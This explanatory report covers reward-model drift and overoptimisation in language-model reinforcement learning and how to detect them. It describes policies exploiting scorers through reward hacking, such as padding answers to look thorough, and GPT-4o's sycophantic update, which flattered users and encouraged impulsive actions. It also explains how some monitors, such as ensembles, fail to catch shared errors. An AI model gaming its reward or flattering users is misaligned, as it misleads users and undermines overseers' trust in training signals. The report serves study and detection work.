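# Detecting and adapting to drift in reward models and training objectives during training

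## How a training reward is produced and checked

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives that output a number (the reward), and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models use this method after a model has learned to predict text, to get it to follow instructions, solve problems and write answers that people like. The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, and how well it matches can change during a run. The model may start to produce outputs that the procedure scores inaccurately, someone may replace the procedure, or the tasks or people's wishes may change. These changes are commonly called drift. Research on drift covers how to notice a change in time and how to respond, for instance by retraining the scorer or giving old data less weight. It includes recent work on language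 models and older work on optimisation under changing objectives.

In this report, the policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The scorer is whatever turns a response into a reward. The standard is the quality that developers want the scorer to measure, such as what informed people would prefer. The reward gap is the average difference between the scorer's reward and the standard on the policy's current responses.

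### One training step

A training step begins when the training program draws a prompt from a large set. The policy writes several responses to the prompt, which differ because it samples each word from a probability distribution. The scorer rates each response. An update then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely, and the program moves on to new prompts.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the adjusted values are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely, with a cap on how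 much a single step can change the policy. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models this way with 16 responses per prompt and followed them for 600 steps.

The update in this calculation depends only on relative scores, so adding ten points to every response would not change it. But if a scorer added a tenth of a point only to answers with bullet lists, hundreds of training steps could produce a policy that writes bullet lists everywhere.

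### Three kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is a verifier, a program or answer key that checks whether a response is correct. For example, it may run generated code against tests or compare the last line of a mathematical solution with the known answer. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that verifiers avoid the cost and noise of human evaluation but need problems with accessible answers. They add that many verifiers judge only the end result, not the steps leading to it.

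Medical advice and explanations of a research field have no answer key, so developers often prompt a language model, called a judge, to score or compare responses using a rubric. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights. In Yang and colleagues' version, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric gives 5 points for naming a symptom that needs urgent care, 3 for the correct dose and 2 for plain language, a response that meets only the first and last gets a reward of 7/10. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in the rubrics of many prompts, so a superficial way of satisfying one of them raises the reward on all those prompts.

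A reward model is a network that developers train on preference labels to give a response a numerical score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual construction as a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number for the whole response. Reward models can score new questions without a reference answer, but Liu and colleagues report that many of them, especially those that output only a number, still do badly when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the responses changes.

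### Learning scores from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early example, InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt by preference. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

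The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such pairs into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual choice. It is about 0.31 if the chosen response's score is 1 higher than the other's, and about 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

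The formula uses only differences between rewards, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself, and average rewards from two separately trained reward models are not comparable until someone puts them on a common scale. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

Their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models did about as well as anyone could expect. However, most of the comparison data came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so accuracy figures like these describe the reward model at the start of a run.

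### Limiting how far the policy moves

To keep the policy near the kind of text that the reward model knows, developers usually charge it for moving away. The measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy π and a reference model π₀, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

KL(π, π₀) = the average, over responses y that π writes, of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

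It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference model gives two possible answers 50% each and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 (with natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat). The penalised objective is then the average of

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where β sets the price of movement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty to stop the policy from straying too far from the original model, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it word by word for the same purpose. The best policy under the objective has a simple form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. A small β therefore lets even slight differences in reward dominate.

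A small example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what can go wrong. Three responses have true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes 60% quality with 40% of an irrelevant feature on which they score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, so the rewards come to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the worst response has the highest reward. Let the reference model write the three responses 60%, 38% and 2% of the time (shares chosen here for illustration). The formula then gives:

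| Penalty β | Share of the worst response | Average reward | Average quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 8% | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 65% | 0.63 | 0.58 | 2.06 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it makes the mediocre second response less likely, but stronger optimisation leads the model to produce the rare bad one. Labellers checking samples from the reference model would see that bad response only once in fifty, so the reward would look sound to them.

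The KL column grows from row to row while quality goes up and then down. KL divergence measures only how much the probabilities have changed, and quality does not have to start falling at any particular value. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on models for legal reasoning, reports an extreme case in which accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the training reward rose and the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. The sample is small, but the decline did not reverse. At the end of training, on a pool of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and the reverse was true of only 4.

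### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher reward goes with better responses. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns high rewards on new prompts too, but the reward no longer tracks the goal.

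People had noticed the effect for years but had not measured it well, because tracking human judgments through a training run takes many labels at many points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always in favour of the one it scored higher. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. For the optimisation they used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

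The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d (α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β the later loss (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the second where log d = α/β − 1. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000.

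The design lets researchers measure the gap between proxy and gold scores throughout a run and vary one factor at a time. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a slower decline. More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The KL penalty acted like stopping the run early, and at a given KL divergence it raised the proxy score with no measurable benefit to the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend heavily on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe value for one method can't be applied to the other.

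Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. A reward model may have been trained only on cases where longer answers were better, for example, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. If the proxy instead equalled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the error would slow improvement but never reverse it. Each extra proxy point would still bring some real gain, half a point if noise and quality varied equally. Some flawed proxies do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere, which still ranks all responses correctly and so can safely be used to select among them.

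The 2022 models are small by present standards, but later experiments have found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one costing 20 times as much graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%.

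Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much movement, measured by KL divergence, a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, only about doubles the logarithm, and so justifies only about twice the KL divergence. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

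All these designs assume a lot about people. Gao and colleagues' gold model is always consistent, whereas InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time. Assuming consistency may be the least serious simplification. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, the gain still grew with data in much the same way, though the fit was somewhat looser. A gold model that is a language model may make some of the same errors as its proxies, which would make the proxies look safer than they are. The gold model also stays fixed, so experiments that use it cannot capture a change in what people want.

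The largest assumption is that labels reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since labellers sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent. Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Preference data that favours supportive answers over accurate ones can reinforce such behaviour. A gold model trained on such data would give the flattering answer a high score, so that answer would count as a success in the experiment.

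In an ordinary run, operators don't have a gold score at every step. They have the reward, the KL divergence and the responses, and perhaps an occasional batch of human judgements. In the runs described above, the reward rose in both the good part and the bad part, so operators can't tell from a rising reward alone whether the responses are getting better by the gold standard.

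## Four kinds of drift and what each one moves

The mean reward on an operator's chart at training step t depends on which prompts the training program drew, what the policy wrote in reply, and how the scorer rated it:

R_t = the average of r_t(x, y), over prompts x from p_t and responses y from π_t

Here p_t is the mix of prompts at step t, π_t is the policy, and r_t(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form of training objective, but with a fixed prompt mix and scorer. In many real runs, both change.

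The chart leaves out a fourth quantity. The standard, r*_t(x, y), is what the response is really worth, and its average over the same prompts and responses is the mean quality Q_t. The reward gap is then

G_t = the average of r_t(x, y) − r*_t(x, y) = R_t − Q_t

The subtraction only makes sense if both quantities are on the same scale, which runs from 0 to 1 in the examples below. Since R_t = Q_t + G_t, the reward can rise because the responses have got better or because the scorer overrates them more. There are four kinds of drift, one for each symbol that can change:

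- Prompt shift is a change in p_t. Developers might add harder mathematics problems halfway through a run, for example.
- Policy shift is a change in π_t while the scorer stays the same. The policy answers the same prompts differently.
- Scorer change is a change in r_t. The same response to the same prompt gets a different score, perhaps because a provider has updated the judge.
- Standard change is a change in r*_t. People want something different, or judge differently, so the same response is worth more or less than before.

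Reinforcement learning exists to produce policy shift, so the term doesn't imply that anything has gone wrong.

### Covariate shift and concept drift

Statisticians have long studied predictors that fail because the data change. A predictor learns from old examples how a label Y depends on an input X. Under covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes but the relationship P(Y | X) stays the same. Under concept shift, also called real drift, P(Y | X) changes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) sets out these definitions, but usage varies. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, which includes covariate shift.

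For a reward model, X is a prompt-response pair and Y is a human judgement of it. Prompt shift and policy shift both change which pairs the reward model scores, so both are covariate shift. Standard change is real drift, because people judge the same pair differently than before.

Covariate shift can do harm even though the correct judgement of each response stays the same. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model generally can't reproduce human preferences exactly, whatever its parameters, so training finds the parameters that best fit the responses in its data. Similarly, a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve can be far off on the next. When the policy changes, its responses change too, and different parameters fit them best. More labels on the old responses don't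 solve this, even in unlimited numbers, because they only give a more precise estimate of the parameters that best fit those old responses.

Policy shift also differs from textbook covariate shift in its cause. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic data while its customer base gradually changes. Prediction errors don't drive that change, but training moves a policy toward whatever scores highly, including responses that the scorer overrates.

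Scorer change has a less exact counterpart. From the policy's side it looks like real drift, because the same response now earns a different reward. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses "criterion drift" for a change that comes from the algorithm's choices rather than the data, and notes that it affects learning in the same way as real drift. In classical reinforcement learning, Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, use "model drift" for a change in the reward function or in how the environment responds to actions. Zhou and colleagues use "query drift" for a change in the probability the model assigns to the training prompts. The prompts themselves stay the same, so this isn't prompt shift as defined here, despite the similar name.

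### The same rise in reward from different causes

Suppose a policy writes some plain responses and some padded ones, which use filler to look thorough. Plain responses have a quality of 0.6, and the scorer gives them 0.6. Padded ones have a quality of only 0.4, but the scorer gives them 0.9. At the start, 10% of responses are padded, so the mean reward is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the mean quality is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Training then makes padding more common, while the scorer keeps giving each kind of response the same score. When 60% of responses are padded, the mean reward has risen to 0.78 and the mean quality has fallen to 0.48.

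For example, *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes the training of a medical reasoning model, attributes some of the model's weakness on factual recall to proxy rewards that favoured longer, more detailed answers.

Now suppose the policy stays the same and a new version of the scorer adds 0.15 to every score. The mean reward again rises from 0.63 to 0.78, but the responses have not changed.

A change of prompts can produce the same curve. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and responses average 0.80 on the easy ones and 0.46 on the hard ones. The mean is 0.63. If easy prompts grow to 94% of the mix, the mean rises to 0.94 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 0.46 = 0.78, although the policy is no better at either kind. Assume for simplicity that the scorer overrates responses by 0.05 on both kinds.

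Finally, suppose people come to expect answers to cite their sources, and the policy's answers, which don't, each lose 0.2 of their worth. The scorer doesn't account for this, so the reward stays at 0.63.

| | Mean reward | Mean quality | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Policy shift: more padding | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Scorer change: 0.15 added to all scores | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
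| Prompt shift: more easy prompts | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Standard change: sources expected | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Prompt shift happens whenever developers vary task difficulty during a run. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) compares four training methods that give the model different amounts of guidance from a teacher on hard problems. More guidance makes a problem easier and raises the expected reward, so the paper warns against comparing training rewards across the methods. On validation problems without guidance, all four reached broadly similar rewards by step 1,200.

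The scorer change in the example is the most harmless kind, because adding a constant to every score doesn't affect GRPO's update. Real changes are less uniform. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight judges scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 came closest to a uniform shift. The newer version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, but 37% of the proposals in the top 30% also changed. Some of that turnover would happen anyway, because a judge's scores vary a little from run to run. The new version of Mistral-Small was also more lenient on average, but the much bigger problem was that it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A policy trained with such a judge would get almost no information about which of its responses were better.

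### How far prompt and policy shift can widen the gap

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on the reward gap for a fixed reward model and a fixed standard:

|G| ≤ C × √L

L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. C measures how far the current prompts and responses have moved from that distribution. It is the root mean square of the ratio of each prompt-response pair's new probability to its old one, with the mean taken over the training distribution. If nothing has moved, C is 1.

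In the padding example, suppose 10% of the reward model's training responses were padded. The model's error is 0.5 on those and zero on the rest, so L = 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 and √L is 0.16. When padding reaches 60%, C is √(0.1 × 6² + 0.9 × 0.44²), or 1.94. The limit, C√L, is therefore 0.31. The actual gap of 0.30 is close to it because the policy has moved toward exactly the responses that the reward model gets wrong.

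If instead only 0.1% of the training responses were padded, L would be 0.00025, and the reward model would look almost perfect on its training data. But C would be 19, and a policy that padded 60% of its responses would still have a gap of 0.30.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. The move from 50% to 94% easy prompts gives a prompt factor of 1.33. They argue that separating the two factors helps with diagnosis, since prompt shift and policy shift have different causes and remedies. But the formula is hard to use for detecting drift, because L depends on the true worth of each response, which they point out pairwise preference labels don't usually reveal directly.

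### What operators can observe

Besides the mean reward, an operator can check an anchor set, a fixed set of responses with frozen human labels that the scorer rates again at intervals. The table shows what each kind of drift changes when it happens alone.

| Observation | Prompt shift | Policy shift | Scorer change | Standard change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Can move | Can move | Can move | Stays the same |
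| Mean reward within each prompt type | Stays the same | Can move | Can move | Stays the same |
| Scores on the anchor set | Stay the same | Stay the same | Move | Stay the same |
| Fresh human labels on current responses | Can move overall, but not within a prompt type | Can move | Stay the same | Move |
| Fresh human labels on the anchors | Stay the same | Stay the same | Stay the same | Move |

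An operator who has only the reward curve can't tell which kind of drift made it rise. A flat curve doesn't rule out drift either, because a change in the standard leaves it flat and two other drifts can cancel each other out. The same problem arises outside language models. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022), on software that estimates flow rates from other measurements, notes that analysing the outcome alone can't distinguish covariate shift from real drift.

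Breaking the reward down by prompt type helps, but only if the prompts within each type stay similar over time. If the mathematics problems get easier, the reward for mathematics rises, which looks like the effect of policy shift. Operators can avoid this mistake by having the policy answer a fixed set of prompts at intervals.

Only a change in the scorer can move anchor scores, because the responses and their labels never change. Li (2026) proves this for judges in *Who Drifted*. For the same reason, anchor scores can't reveal that a policy is exploiting an unchanged scorer. In the padding example, they would be the same at the start and the end, even though quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. If the anchor set included padded responses, developers might notice from the start that the scorer gave them 0.9 and people gave them 0.4, but they still wouldn't learn that the policy had begun to write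 more of them. A trick that the policy discovers at step 300 probably won't be in the anchor set.

Anchors also need to resemble the responses that the scorer rates. In Zhang and Yang's tests, the Mistral judge that gave nearly all research proposals the same score could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones, so an anchor set of code reviews would not have revealed the failure.

Of the checks in the table, only fresh human labels on current responses show a fall in quality when padding increases. These labels also fall when the raters' standard changes, but relabeling the anchors distinguishes the two cases. The policy has got worse if people give these old responses the same labels as before, and the standard has changed if they now rate them lower. Li makes the related point that frozen labels become a weaker reference if the standard drifts, and so need refreshing.

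These patterns are clearest soon after a change. A new scorer does not change the human labels on current responses at first, but the policy then learns from the new scores, which causes policy shift. Some apparent drift is actually a fault in the evaluation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, lists several problems in which the training reward rises while held-out quality falls. In one, the training and evaluation programs format the prompts differently.

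### Cases that test the definitions

When a policy truly improves, it also undergoes policy shift and its reward rises, as in the padding example, but the reward gap distinguishes the two cases. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured this gap while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge that estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the answer key. They also checked every response against the key but left the result out of the reward. After 100 steps, accuracy on a separate test had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, and the gap between reward and true accuracy had stayed stable. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, which suggests that the judge produced most of the gain. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, and they used it to train models only on mathematics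 problems with definite answers, where the gap is easy to measure.

Their second experiment shows that training can still work when the judge is overconfident. They trained only on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed. The judge's estimated chance of a correct answer on these problems averaged 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Accuracy on the separate test still rose by 1.9 points. Overestimates do harm when they are larger for some responses to a prompt than for others, and the reward gap can miss this because it is an average. If a scorer overrates half of the responses by 0.2 and underrates the rest by 0.2, the gap is zero, but the scorer may well score wrong responses above correct ones.

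When every response comes to meet a rubric criterion, such as using plain language, only the policy has changed, and for the better. The judge applies the criterion as before, and people still value it. But the criterion now adds the same amount to every response's score, so it no longer affects the update. From then on, the policy learns only from the remaining criteria, including any flawed ones.

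When a reward depends on comparisons between responses, scorer change has to mean a different verdict on the same pair. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a fixed judge compares responses to the same prompt, and a response's reward on each criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A response that won 70% of its comparisons early in training might win only 30% later because the other responses have improved. This is policy shift, because the judge would still decide each pairing as it did before. The mean reward is also of little use here, because if each win for one response counts as a loss for another, the mean is always one half, however good the responses are.

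The same method changes the scorer on purpose. Every 100 steps it adds a criterion that takes half the total weight, and the earlier criteria share the other half equally. The original criterion's weight therefore falls from 1 to 1/2, then to 1/4 and 1/6. None of these changes would show up in a mean fixed at one half.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Rewards often combine several signals, each with a weight:

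r_t = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Adding a signal or changing a signal's weight is a scorer change, even if each existing signal still gives every response the same score. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which Lambert discusses, was a change of this kind. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

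OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no weights or training curves, so outsiders can't test the explanation.

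A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has a quarter of the weight, the honest response wins by 0.725 to 0.60. If feedback has half the weight, the flattering one wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The order reverses when feedback has about 43% of the weight. Two changes that each moved a quarter of the weight from the primary signal to feedback would be safe separately but harmful together. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but that in combination they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy.

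By OpenAI's stated standard, this was a scorer change followed by policy shift. The standard hadn't changed, since the company's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. But the prompts had changed. OpenAI writes that it was seeing more users seek deeply personal advice than it had a year earlier. Flattery can do more harm in such conversations, so a reward gap measured on an older mix of prompts could have understated the problem.

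Several checks missed it. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared test sets, generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy specifically. In A/B tests, the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

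The A/B tests did supply fresh human judgements of current responses, which should reveal a harmful policy shift. But they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If users tend to approve of flattery in the moment, the reward and the test have the same error. OpenAI said in its first post on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The update may have had hardly any reward gap when measured against users' immediate approval.

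## Signs that a reward model no longer tracks quality

In reward hacking, a policy learns to exploit the errors of a fixed reward model, so the reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Human labels on the policy's current responses would reveal this, but collecting them is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for quantities that a training program can compute often and that should change as reward and quality diverge.

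A sign becomes a detector once someone sets a threshold for raising an alarm. The detector's recall is the share of failing runs it flags. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs it flags.

### Distance from the reference model

KL divergence is the sign that takes the least compute to measure. A training program that uses a KL penalty already computes it, and any other program needs only one extra pass of each response through the reference model. While the prompts and the scorer stay the same, the reward gap can change only if the policy's responses change.

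Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how much the gap between reward and quality can change. If both run from 0 to 1, the limit is √(2 × KL), so a divergence of 0.01 allows a change of at most 0.14. But useful training often moves the policy much further, and the limit soon becomes uninformative. In the earlier example, padded responses grow from 10% to 60% of the policy's output. The divergence is then 0.6 × log 6 + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9), or 0.75, and the limit is 1.22, although no gap on this scale can exceed 1.

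The divergence would also be 0.75 if the share of some better kind of response, such as answers with accurate sources, had risen from 10% to 60%. An operator can learn from one run the divergence at which quality peaked, but Gao and colleagues showed that this value doesn't carry over to a different optimisation method.

Operators also need to know whether their chart shows divergence per token (a word or part of a word) or per response. Many programs log the average per token, and an average of 0.01 adds up to 5 over a 500-token response. This may partly explain why the legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* lost a third of its accuracy while the logged value stayed below 0.01.

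### Disagreement among reward models

Another approach is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same preference data, each from a different random starting point, and measure how much their scores for a response differ. Training on the same data makes their scores similar on familiar responses, but each model extrapolates differently to unfamiliar ones, so the scores should diverge as the policy moves away from the data. This requires training several reward models and scoring every response with each of them.

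*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models against a gold reward model. Two of its methods use the differences between members' scores. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. With best-of-n sampling, neither method led to overoptimisation. With reinforcement learning, both reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. The need for that penalty suggests that the policy had learned to produce some responses that every member overrated.

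Such responses are the main weakness of the approach. Member i's score for a response is

score = quality + a + bᵢ

where a is the error that all members share and bᵢ is the error of that member alone. The spread of the scores depends only on the bᵢ. Suppose three members all give 0.9 to a padded response whose quality is 0.4, and give 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to an unusual response whose quality is 0.6. The standard deviation is zero for the padded response and 0.16 for the unusual one. An operator watching disagreement would investigate the response that the ensemble scored correctly on average and ignore the one that it overrated by half a point.

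Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that shared errors persist in real ensembles of reward models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports their result, derives mathematically that an ensemble cannot detect errors all its members share. It also notes that ensembles help most when their members differ before they are trained on preference data. Members that differ only in their random seed are trained on the same text and the same labels, so if the labels favour flattery, every member is likely to learn to favour it too.

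### Outliers in the reward model's representation

A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before computing a score. *InfoRM* (2024) trains this representation with an information bottleneck, an additional objective that keeps information that helps predict the preference labels and discards the rest. In this representation, responses that exploit the reward model tend to be outliers, far from the responses the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. *InfoRM* measures this with a Cluster Separation Index, calculated by clustering the policy's current responses and measuring how far the clusters deviate from those earlier responses. The index rose sharply when outliers appeared.

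Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the clusters with a statistical test on each response. Let z be the response's representation, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of the starting model's responses. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response is from the mean in standard deviations, so a small shift produces a large distance in a direction where the starting model's responses varied little. For example, if a representation has two uncorrelated dimensions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a response 2 units from the mean along the first has D² = 4, while a response 0.5 units away along the second has D² = 25. If the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, and the chance of a value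 of at least 4 is 14%, compared with about four in a million for a value of at least 25.

Miao and colleagues flag a response if this chance is below 1%, and they track the share of flagged responses during training. The share should stay near 1% if nothing has changed. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that responses that exploited the reward model were outliers and normal ones were not. However, they used GPT-4 to decide which responses were exploits, so an exploit that also fooled GPT-4 would have counted as normal.

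The test depends on the bottleneck. *InfoRM* found only a weak link between outliers and overoptimised responses in ordinary reward models. A developer with an ordinary reward model could train a second one with a bottleneck and use it only for monitoring, but would then have to train and run two models.

The test also evaluates each response separately, so it can miss changes in how common a kind of response is. If a tenth of the starting model's responses were padded, μ and Σ already reflect padding. In a representation with many dimensions, a padded response will then rarely count as an outlier, even after the policy pads most of its answers.

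*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) examines the policy's internal states for signs of overoptimisation. In its case study, a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and these states differed clearly between eight overoptimised responses and eight normal ones. But the states for the same response also changed a lot between training steps, so a threshold set early in a run could raise alarms later just because the policy had kept learning.

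### Editing responses and scoring them again

In a stress test, an editor changes a response in a controlled way and the reward model scores it again. The score should hardly fall when the editor removes only filler, headings or a closing compliment, but it should fall a lot when the editor inserts a factual error without changing the style.

In the padding example, removing the filler from a padded response lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6 although its quality rises. This edit lowers the mean reward by 0.03 when 10% of responses are padded and by 0.18 when 60% are. A growing difference is a warning sign, and measuring it requires no human labels, only an edit and a second score for each sampled response. However, the test only catches exploits that someone has thought to edit out, and someone has to check that the edits leave the content intact.

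Shihab, Akter and Sharma named this approach Evaluator Stress Tests in 2026. An earlier version of their study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), used six other detectors on games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. Together the detectors had 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, so about one alarm in five was false and they missed nearly one in five hacked episodes.

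Two of the six detectors would be of little use for training language models, because they compare the proxy reward with the true one. One of them raises an alarm when the correlation between the two rewards falls by more than 0.5, which works in a game whose designers can write down the true objective. The researchers chose the thresholds by cross-validation on the same 2,156 expert-labelled episodes they used to measure the reported accuracy. The other 13,091 episodes had no labels, so the researchers counted an episode as hacked if three of the six detectors agreed, a method they acknowledge is circular.

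### Held-out evaluations

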